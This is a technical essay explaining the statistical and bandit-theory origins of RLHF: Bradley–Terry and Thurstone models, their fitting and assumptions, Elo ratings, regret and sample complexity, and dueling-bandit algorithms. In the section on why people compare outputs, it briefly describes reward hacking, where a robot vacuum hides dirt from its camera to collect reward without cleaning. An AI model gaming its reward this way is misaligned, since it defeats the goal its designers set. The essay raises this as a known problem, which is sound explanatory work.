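# From Bradley–Terry models and preference-based reinforcement learning to RLHF

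## Reinforcement learning, human comparisons and theoretical guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Usually, a person compares two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to many thousands of these choices, then train the system further until its outputs score well. Around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, RLHF was the central step in the accepted method for turning a language model, which predicts text, into an assistant that answers requests.

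Most components of RLHF are older than its name. Statisticians have a theory of paired comparisons, which are judgments of which of two items is better, without scores. The model that RLHF most often borrows from this theory was published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Bandit theory, a branch of machine learning, deals with learners that must choose among options while still finding out how good they are. From 2011, another group of researchers worked on reinforcement learning with comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Which of these fields' formulas, procedures and theorems did the developers of language models keep, which did they simplify or drop, and why?

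### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Lambert's *Training Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, uses the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature, which is the *state*, and switches the heater on or off, which is the *action*. The room warms or cools, and the thermostat receives a *reward*, a number that rates the step. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. A thermostat that starts with a random policy can learn, after enough trials, to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

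Suppose the room starts at 67°, gains 2° per step with the heater on and loses 1° with it off. The reward is minus the number of degrees between the new temperature and 70°. Over four steps, the obvious policy takes the room to 69°, 71°, 70° and 69°, for rewards of −1, −1, 0 and −1. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and any unbroken stretch of it is a *segment*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, here −3. A policy that always keeps the heater on ends at 75° with a return of −10.

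Many problems also have a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return of a trajectory τ, with states s and actions a, as

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, the obvious policy's return is −1 − 0.9 − 0 − 0.729 = −2.629. When the policy or the environment involves chance, the aim is to maximize the expected return. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. A language model is a policy of this kind, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

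### Bandits: reinforcement learning with a single step

A *bandit* problem is a reinforcement learning problem in which every episode lasts one step. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown payouts and sees what the chosen machine pays. The choices don't change the machines. The thermostat's problem is not a bandit problem, because heating the room now changes its later temperature. In a *contextual bandit* problem, the learner gets some information before each choice. An example is a news site choosing a headline based on the reader's country, provided the choice doesn't affect who visits next.

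RLHF for language models usually takes this second form. The prompt is the context, the complete response is the action, and the whole response receives one reward. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the response does not determine the next prompt, and implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1. Generation can still be described token by token, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that appending a token to a text has a deterministic outcome. The learner therefore has no unknown environment to explore, and the simpler description loses nothing in that respect.

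In robot control, researchers commonly assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and a network that learns under this assumption can divide the credit among the steps. The bandit description gives a response of several hundred words a single reward, which doesn't show which words earned it. It also suits single answers better than long conversations or software agents, where a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Lambert notes that developers can model such cases with a longer horizon, which brings back the full reinforcement learning problem.

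### Why people compare outputs and do not score them

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties with rewards that engineers design by hand. First, a system may collect the reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. Second, a reward often has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these purposes can conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, call for an infinitely negative reward, which the algorithms cannot process, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when a task has several aims, the designer must set the trade-off between them, even though nobody may know the right one.

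People can give the rewards themselves, as in TAMER, an early system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which a human trainer scored the learner's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) dealt with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score step by step. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge a small sample of behavior and trained a network on those judgments. The network then supplied the rewards for all other behavior.

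That argument supports learning a reward from people, but people could still give scores instead of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from experience, without a measured error rate. They also ran a related test in which a program that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact scores. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that scores were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. No human took part, so the test shows an advantage for the learning algorithm but doesn't show whether people are more consistent when they compare. Kaufmann and colleagues give a plausible reason why they might be. Someone giving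 a score needs a standard in mind, which can differ between raters and drift over time, whereas in a comparison the other item is the standard.

Asking which of two responses is better yields at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 5 can carry about 2.3 bits. Wirth and colleagues doubted whether people can provide the extra information reliably. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data. Even when raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss for training. Comparisons also record only relative quality, so a response can win even when both are wrong.

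### The RLHF pipeline

In the standard pipeline for a language model, people first write demonstrations, which are good responses to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people compare them. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons to score responses, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the log odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference in their scores. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference policy, which is the model as it was at the start of this step.

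The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how far a probability distribution P departs from another, Q. It is zero when the two agree, grows as P puts weight on outcomes that Q makes rare, and generally changes if P and Q swap places. In RLHF, P is the policy in training and Q is the reference policy, and the developer maximizes

expected reward − β × KL divergence.

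Lowering β allows the model to move further from its starting point to increase the reward, but raises the risk that it will produce responses the reward model scores too highly.

### Two names for overlapping work

The name *preference-based reinforcement learning* (PbRL) is older than RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the setting to two independent 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. Two years later, in their preliminary survey *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz still found it unclear what exactly preference learning was and how it related to other reinforcement learning tasks. A fuller survey by Wirth and colleagues defined the setting by its feedback, which indicates relative instead of absolute value. It covered methods that train a policy directly on comparisons and methods that first learn a numerical utility function,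 or reward model.

The term "RLHF" came into use afterwards. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used both the full phrase and the abbreviation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, and cited Christiano and colleagues (2017) for the method. Lambert's lecture slides also list the 2017 work as RLHF, but it meets the definition of PbRL just as well. The phrase "preference-based reinforcement learning" appears in the 2017 paper only in the titles of works it cites, and "RLHF" does not appear at all, so Kaufmann and colleagues are wrong to state that Christiano and colleagues used the term PbRL.

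The older name, preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), is still in use, for instance in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024). Writers also disagree about the scope of these terms. Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF as the umbrella term, which includes corrections, numerical scores and comments in plain language, and PbRL for the part that deals with relative feedback. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook treats RLHF as part of "preference fine-tuning", a family that also includes methods without a reward model. A difference in name between two papers is therefore weak evidence that their methods differ.

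### Regret, sample complexity and what a guarantee covers

Theorists evaluate learning algorithms mainly in two ways. One is *regret*, the total loss over all rounds from choosing options other than the best one. Suppose that 70% of a news site's readers click on one headline and 50% on another. Each time the site shows the weaker headline, it loses 0.2 clicks on average, so showing it 20 times in 100 rounds gives a regret of 4 clicks.

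How fast regret grows matters most. A site that tosses a coin in every round has a regret of 10 clicks after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000, because it never learns. An algorithm whose regret equals the square root of the number of rounds also has a regret of 10 clicks after 100 rounds, but only 100 after 10,000. Its average regret per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps falling.

*Sample complexity* is the number of observations that suffices for a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sufficient number of comparisons:

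n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε, the permitted error, and δ, the permitted probability of failure, are both 0.05, which gives 738 comparisons. Halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the number to 2,952, while cutting δ to 0.01 raises it only to 1,060. Regret is the natural measure when every bad choice during learning hurts someone, as on a live website. Sample complexity suits a developer who pays raters by the comparison and cares only about the final result.

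The figure of 738 holds only if the comparisons are independent and come from the same mix of prompts and raters that the developer wants to know about. If eight raters who share a taste for long answers supply all 738 comparisons, the formula gives the same number, but the estimate may be badly off.

Guarantees for RLHF are also conditional. If the assumptions hold, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a stated amount with a stated probability, or the regret stays below a stated curve. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, almost all of this work assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits and that some setting of the model reproduces the real reward, the way people answer, or the way the environment behaves. Nobody can confirm that a given network can represent the true reward function for human taste in essays. Many results also assume that the reward is a weighted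 sum of known features, or that a particular link function (the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning) describes human choices.

A guarantee can also be true but too loose to be useful. For Dueling Posterior Sampling, an algorithm that Novoseller and colleagues published in 2020, expected regret grows in the long run no faster than the number of states times the square root of the number of rounds. This bound is informative for a robot in a small grid of rooms. But when a language model is described token by token, every distinct text is a state. The models of Askell and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ texts of just ten tokens, so the bound is far above any loss that could occur in practice. Later theorists avoided this problem by replacing the number of states with measures of how complex the class of models is,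 which requires further assumptions about the class.

### Three ways theory can reach practice

Developers can take a formula or a procedure from theory, or rely on a theoretical guarantee, without committing to the others. The use of a formula is the easiest to establish because it appears in the training code. Developers who fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula are clearly using it, whether or not they accept its assumptions.

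Procedures, such as rules for deciding which pairs to show people, are often copied only loosely. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed, as a rough approximation of choosing the most informative question, and found that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Such differences matter because a regret bound applies only to the algorithm it was proved for. The bound for Dueling Posterior Sampling covers a learner that selects trajectories by their probability of being the best. It does not cover a developer who shows raters random pairs, because that is a different algorithm.

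A developer who relied on a guarantee would buy a certain number of comparisons because a theorem gave that number, or release a model because a theorem limited how far it could fall short. Evidence of this would be a calculation with actual values for the constants and some check of the assumptions. A citation would not be enough, nor would a model that works well, since it may work for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Dates help settle some cases. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) produced the first work on guarantees for learning an optimal policy online from comparisons of trajectories. Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots and Atari players on such comparisons three years earlier.

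## The Bradley–Terry model: turning comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one beats the other. Statisticians usually use it in reverse, estimating the scores from a record of wins and losses.

### Handwriting, chess and taste tests

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which he called a "discriminal process". The strength of this reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer prefers whichever specimen produces the stronger reaction on that occasion.

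The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on a different problem, ranking chess players who had not all met each other equally often. His paper, usually dated 1929, contains the formula now named after Bradley and Terry. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula, worked out how to fit it and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924.

Most later researchers seem not to have known the paper. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952 while working on taste tests, in which people judge best when they have only a few samples. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley calls the approach a "heuristic extension" of the two-item case. Most of the theoretical justifications came after 1952. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice in 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett published an extension to full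 rankings in 1975.

### The formula in two forms

Let πᵢ be the strength of item i, a positive number. The model states that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Taking the natural logarithm of each strength gives the score sᵢ = log πᵢ, and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where σ is the logistic curve. The log odds of a win equal the difference in scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

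Suppose A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, B beats C in 30 of 40, and nobody compares A with C. The odds of A beating B are 30 to 10, so the fitted gap between their scores is log 3, or about 1.10. The gap between B and C is the same. Adding the two gaps puts A ahead of C by 2 log 3 = log 9, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time.

That 90% follows from the rule that odds multiply along a chain (here 3 × 3 = 9), not from direct evidence in the 80 comparisons. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955, and show that it implies the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula also implies the rule, so the two are equivalent.

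### Fitting the scores

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of all the individual results. Its logarithm is the log-likelihood:

ℓ(s) = Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The sum runs over every ordered pair, so each pair contributes one term for i's wins and another for j's. For the example,

ℓ = 30 log σ(s_A − s_B) + 10 log σ(s_B − s_A) + 30 log σ(s_B − s_C) + 10 log σ(s_C − s_B)

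If the three scores are equal, each outcome has probability ½ and ℓ = 80 log ½ = −55.5. Gaps of log 3 maximize ℓ, raising it to −45.0 and making the recorded results about 35,000 times as probable as under equal scores.

To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each score and set it to zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so with nᵢⱼ for the total number of comparisons between i and j, the condition for item i is

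Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The left side is the number of comparisons that i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. For A, the equation is 30 = 40 σ(s_A − s_B), which gives a winning probability of 75% and a score gap of log 3. Once the schedule of comparisons is known, the fit depends only on each item's total wins, not on which opponents it beat. Hamilton and colleagues credit Bühlmann and Huber with showing in 1963 that only the Bradley–Terry model has this property.

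The same calculation is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each comparison becomes a row of data with 1 for the first item, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The outcome is whether the first item won, and the weights are the scores. For A against B, the row is (1, −1, 0), so the weighted sum is s_A − s_B. Ordinary statistical software can therefore fit the model, and can estimate an order effect, such as the advantage of playing white in chess, with one extra coefficient.

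### Why only differences count

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions either. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the scores themselves, so the analyst has to pick a convention. Zermelo made the strengths add up to a fixed total. Many statisticians make the scores add up to zero, which gives 1.10, 0 and −1.10 in the example. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) points out that an item's strength is then its odds of beating an average opponent.

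If the items fall into two groups and no item in one is ever compared with an item in the other, each group has its own free constant, and scores cannot be compared across the groups. This matters for reward models because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the likelihood. If a poem written for one prompt scores higher than code written for another, that is not by itself evidence that people would prefer the poem.

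### When a best fit exists, and how to compute it

If A had won all 40 comparisons with B, raising A's score would always increase the likelihood, so no finite score would be the best. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite maximum exists if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) gives the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A unique finite maximum exists if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. In the example, the ten upsets in each pair provide the path from C back to A. Without them, the data would rank the items but not determine how far apart their scores should be.

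One remedy is a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any data. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to adding one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent with a score of 0. An item that won all 40 of its comparisons against an opponent with that score would get a strength of 41 instead of infinity.

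Except in simple cases, the equations have no closed-form solution. Zermelo rearranged the condition for the maximum into an update that the analyst repeats until the strengths stop changing:

new πᵢ = (total wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

If A, B and C all start at 1, the first round gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The implied chance that A beats C is 75% after one round, 83% after two, 87% after three and 88% after four, on its way to 90%. When a finite maximum exists, the procedure reaches it from any positive starting values, but often slowly. Newman grouped the terms differently:

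new πᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

This version has the same solution, and Newman found that it was over a hundred times faster on some data. It solves the example exactly in two passes if the analyst updates A, B and C in turn.

Han and colleagues found that the speed depends on updating the strengths one at a time. When all the strengths change at once, the faster formula can fail to converge. In the example, strengths that start at 1, 2 and 1 alternate forever between (6, 1, ⅔) and (3, 2, ⅓).

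### Thurstone's curve and the logistic curve

Thurstone's account gives the scores a psychological meaning. On each occasion, item i produces a reaction Xᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise, and the person picks the item with the larger reaction. Economists call this a *random utility* model. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. The full law reads

s₁ − s₂ = z √(d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂)

Here z is the value at which the standard normal curve reaches the observed share of wins, d₁ and d₂ are the spreads of the two reactions, and r is the correlation between them. The law thus allows for items that people find hard to judge consistently. Thurstone often used a simplification called Case V, in which the square root is the same for all pairs. The probability that item i beats item j is then Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ) in suitable units, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. *An Experimental Study of Nationality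 Preferences* (1928) applied Case V to a group of observers.

The Bradley–Terry formula results from the same account with a different noise distribution, the Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^−x). The probability that i wins is the chance that Xⱼ falls below Xᵢ, averaged over all values x that Xᵢ can take. Writing π for e^s, this is

P(i beats j) = ∫ πᵢ e^−x exp(−(πᵢ + πⱼ) e^−x) dx

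Substituting u = e^−x turns the integral into ∫ πᵢ exp(−(πᵢ + πⱼ)u) du, taken from 0 to infinity, which equals πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for assuming Gumbel noise. Thompson and Singh assumed that a sensation arises from a large number of small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest stimulus, its distribution is approximately Gumbel for many common distributions of stimuli, which leads to Bradley–Terry. This mechanism is possible, but we can't tell from a record of wins and losses whether people's sensations arise this way.

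The two curves also make similar predictions. In the example, A has a 91% chance of beating C under Thurstone's normal curve and a 90% chance under the logistic. The predictions differ more when items are further apart. In a chain of five steps, where each item has a 75% chance of beating the one below it, the bottom item beats the top one about once in 244 comparisons under the logistic curve and once in 2,700 under the normal. Telling the two curves apart would therefore require a large number of very lopsided comparisons. Bradley preferred the logistic version because it had more extensions, and it is also simpler to compute.

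### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, developed a rating system that the United States Chess Federation has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Glickman traces it to Zermelo's model, but Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, derived it from normally distributed performances with a standard deviation of 200 points, which is closer to Thurstone. The version now common outside official chess uses the logistic curve:

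P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

The Elo rating system is the Bradley–Terry model with scores in a different unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of log 3 is about 191 points, so A, B and C could have ratings of 1691, 1500 and 1309. Leaderboards for AI models often use this scale.

Elo's system also updates ratings without refitting the whole history:

new R = old R + K(W − Wₑ)

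W is the player's actual score, Wₑ is the expected score, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 10, a player who is 200 points ahead gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. When the logistic curve gives the expected score, each update is one step of gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the latest game. The rule suits players whose strength changes over time, but the final ratings depend on the order of the games, unlike ratings fitted to all the games at once.

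### Choosing from more than two options

Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. The probability of choosing an item from any set is then its strength divided by the total strength of the set. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, a person picks A from the three with probability 9/13, or about 69%.

The *Plackett–Luce model* builds a ranking from a series of such choices, in which the person picks the best item, removes it, and picks again from the rest. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 9/13 × 3/4, or 52%. The random utility account with Gumbel noise gives the same result if the person ranks the items by their reactions. With only two items, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

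A developer who collects rankings can use this formula or split each ranking into pairs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that these pairs may depend on each other, even though the analyst treats them as independent. For example, a ranking of four responses yields six pairs, but the three pairs of responses ranked next to each other determine the order of the other three pairs.

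### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that each item has a single hidden score. For 100 items the model has 99 free numbers, whereas a table with a separate probability for every pair would have 4,950. Having fewer numbers lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made, but using a single score also rules out cycles. If rock usually beats scissors and scissors usually beats paper, then under the model rock must usually beat paper. A single score also averages over people who disagree. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 example, one taster chose the roast pork from pigs on the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10.

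Analysts can test this assumption when people compare the same pairs repeatedly. Bradley fitted the model to 372 taste comparisons of four versions of a product, two of which were never compared with each other. Predicted and observed wins differed by an amount that chance alone would equal or exceed about 36% of the time, so these data gave no reason to reject the model. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted data on food and consumer products well. When it failed, the cause was often an item with a characteristic that the others lacked. This is a reason for caution in applying the model to AI responses, which can differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other ways at once.

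The likelihood also treats the judgments as independent. If one person judges the same pair 40 times and remembers the first answer, the 40 judgments provide little more evidence than one would. Fitting the model as if they were independent may not change the scores much, but it will make the calculated uncertainty far too small.

Luce's axiom adds the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the axiom requires a one-third chance for each option, although the commuter would more plausibly still drive half the time. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because they have no third option, but it can arise when raters rank several responses together and two are nearly identical.

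Finally, the model assumes that errors vanish as the gap between scores grows. The lower-scored item wins 5% of the time at a gap of 3 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. But people also click the wrong button or misread the question, whatever the gap. Suppose A is plainly better than B, and B is plainly better than C, but raters slip in 5% of comparisons. A model fitted to comparisons of A with B and B with C gives odds of 19 to 1 for each of those pairs. It therefore predicts that A beats C with odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7% of the time. With the same rate of slips, A would win only 95% of the time.

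RLHF keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the table of separate scores with a function. Fang and colleagues write the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward model. Separate scores would not work for a prompt with two responses and a single judgment, because the winner's score would grow without limit. A shared network can learn from other prompts, but if it orders every training pair correctly, training can still raise the likelihood by widening all the gaps between scores, unless it stops early or penalizes large scores. Bradley's test of fit also can't be used with only one judgment per pair.

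## Dueling bandits: choosing pairs to compare with bounded regret

The Bradley–Terry model takes a record of comparisons as given. A search engine that learns from its users also has to choose which comparisons to make, and each one affects the results a user gets. Yue and Joachims (2009) formalized this problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In each round, the learner picks two options and observes only which one won. It has to find the best option while keeping the total loss from choosing worse ones as small as possible.

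### Getting preferences from clicks

A retrieval function ranks documents for a query. Counting clicks is a poor way to judge one, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. *Interleaving* avoids this problem by mixing the results of two functions in a single list. Zhang, Gao and colleagues explain in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) that the "team-draft" version works like picking teams for a game.

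Suppose function 1 ranks the documents a, b, c, d and function 2 ranks them b, c, a, e. A coin toss picks function 1 to go first, so it contributes a, then function 2 contributes b. The second toss picks function 2, which contributes c, then function 1 adds d, its best remaining document. The user sees a, b, c, d. If the user clicks only on c, function 2 wins the comparison. Since a coin toss decides which function goes first in each round, neither has a lasting advantage in position.

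### A regret that charges for both options

Yue and Joachims write the probability that function w beats function w′ as ½ + ε(w, w′). The margin ε is 0.1 if w wins 60% of the time. If w* is the best function, the regret after T rounds is

Δ_T = Σ [ε(w*, wₜ) + ε(w*, w′ₜ)]

The sum runs over the rounds, and wₜ and w′ₜ are the two functions compared in round t. If the best function would beat one of them 60% of the time and the other 70% of the time, the round adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the regret. Many later papers halve the sum, which doesn't affect conclusions about how fast regret grows.

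Counting regret for both options makes sense because the user sees results from both. A round then adds no regret only when the learner compares the best function with itself. Such a round provides no information, so the learner can't learn anything without incurring regret. It never observes this regret because it sees wins and losses but not the probabilities behind them.

### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

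Yue and Joachims describe each retrieval function by a list of d numbers, such as the weights that it gives to different features of a document. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, starts from one such list and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random direction u.
2. Move a distance δ from the current function w in that direction to get a challenger, w′.
3. Interleave the results of w and w′ for the next query and observe which function wins.
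4. If w′ wins, move w a distance γ in the direction u. Otherwise, leave w where it is.

If a move would leave the permitted region, the algorithm takes the nearest point inside it.

To see why this works, suppose w is a single number with hidden value −w², so that the best choice is 0, and the logistic curve converts differences in value into probabilities of winning. If the current function is at −2 and δ is 0.5, a challenger at −1.5 wins 85% of the time, while one at −2.5 wins 10% of the time. The algorithm tries both directions equally often, so its average move is about 0.38γ towards the best choice. When w consists of many numbers, the average move follows the direction in which the chance of winning rises fastest (the gradient) in a slightly smoothed version of the problem, even though the algorithm never measures that direction.

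The choice of δ involves a trade-off. If w has already reached 0, a challenger at 0.5 or −0.5 still costs 0.06 per round, so a large δ is expensive forever. With a small δ, the two functions are almost equally good and each result is close to a coin toss. The proof balances these costs by making δ shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), which gives

expected regret ≤ 2λ T^(3/4) √(26RdL)

Here R is the radius of the permitted region, L limits how quickly the winning probability can change as the functions change, and λ approaches 1 as T grows. The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

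The theorem requires the hidden value function to be smooth and strictly concave, so it has a single peak. The link function must be smooth and symmetric, so that swapping the two options swaps their chances of winning, and it must be steepest where the options are equally good. The logistic curve meets these conditions. The permitted region must be convex, and the outcomes of different comparisons must be independent.

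Yue and Joachims also simulated web search with 1,000 real queries, 367 features per document and artificial users. Functions learned from ten million comparisons alone scored between 0.589 and 0.596 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. This was close to the 0.612 scored by a standard method that learned from relevance labels on individual documents.

The theorem does not explain this result. Yue and Joachims acknowledge that the simulation broke several of the theorem's assumptions, including that the value function has no jumps and only one peak. Their function jumped whenever two documents changed places, and it had more than one peak. Even if the theorem had applied, with R and L both equal to 1, its upper bound on average regret after ten million rounds would have been about 3.5 per round, although regret in a single round cannot exceed 1. The bound would have fallen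 below 1 only after about 1.5 billion rounds.

*Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (2019) found a more basic problem with the proof, which does not cover linear functions, the simplest and most common kind. A linear function ranks documents by a weighted sum of their features, so dividing all the weights by 1,000 leaves every ranking unchanged. Shrinking the weights of two linear functions of different quality therefore brings the functions as close together as we like without changing the gap in quality. The proof assumes a smooth value function, and no smooth value function can behave this way. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) limits this conclusion to deterministic linear functions, which leaves open the case of functions that rank partly at random.

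### Choosing from a fixed list

A company installing a search engine for a new customer may have only a few ready-made retrieval functions to choose from. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, also from 2009, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied this version, with K options and no distances between them. They replaced the smoothness assumptions with two conditions on the margins. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C.

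*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A's margin over C to be at least as large as the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires it to be no larger than the sum of those two margins. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C between 60% and 65% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 64.7%. Both this model and Thurstone's model with equal spreads always satisfy the two conditions.

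Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, picks a random candidate and compares it with each remaining option in turn. After t comparisons between the candidate and an option, the uncertainty in the observed win rate is

√(log(TK²) / t)

The algorithm drops an option when the candidate's lead over it exceeds this uncertainty. When an option leads the candidate by that much, it becomes the new candidate. The better version of the algorithm then also drops every option that was behind the old candidate, even if the gap was smaller than the uncertainty. Once one option is left, the algorithm compares it with itself for the remaining rounds. With six options and a million rounds, a 60% win rate becomes decisive after about 1,740 comparisons, and a 55% win rate after about 6,960.

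With K options and T rounds, the expected regret is at most a constant times (K/ε) log T, where ε is the best option's margin over the second best. Separating two options takes about (log T)/ε² comparisons. If each comparison adds about ε to the regret, each opponent adds about (log T)/ε in total. Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the (K/ε) log T bound by more than a constant factor on all problems of this kind. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and T^(3/4) by about 32.

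This problem also shows how regret differs from sample complexity. Suppose two bad options lose to the best one almost every time, and one beats the other 51% of the time. Telling them apart takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, each with a regret of nearly 1. A tournament designed to use few comparisons may still compare these two until it finds the better one. Interleaved Filter avoids this because a much better option soon replaces a bad candidate.

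### Six search functions at arXiv.org

Real preferences did not fit these conditions. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, reported interleaving tests of six retrieval functions in arXiv.org's search engine. The table gives the estimated percentage of comparisons in which the row function beat the column function.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 54 | 61 | 61 |
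| B | 45 | – | 55 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 45 | – | 54 | 51 | 56 |
| D | 46 | 44 | 46 | – | 54 | 50 |
| E | 39 | 42 | 49 | 46 | – | 51 |
| F | 39 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 49 | – |

A is the best function because it beats all the others. Strong transitivity would require A to beat D at least as often as B does, but A beats D only 54% of the time, while B beats D 56% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this pattern, because a higher score means a better chance against every opponent.

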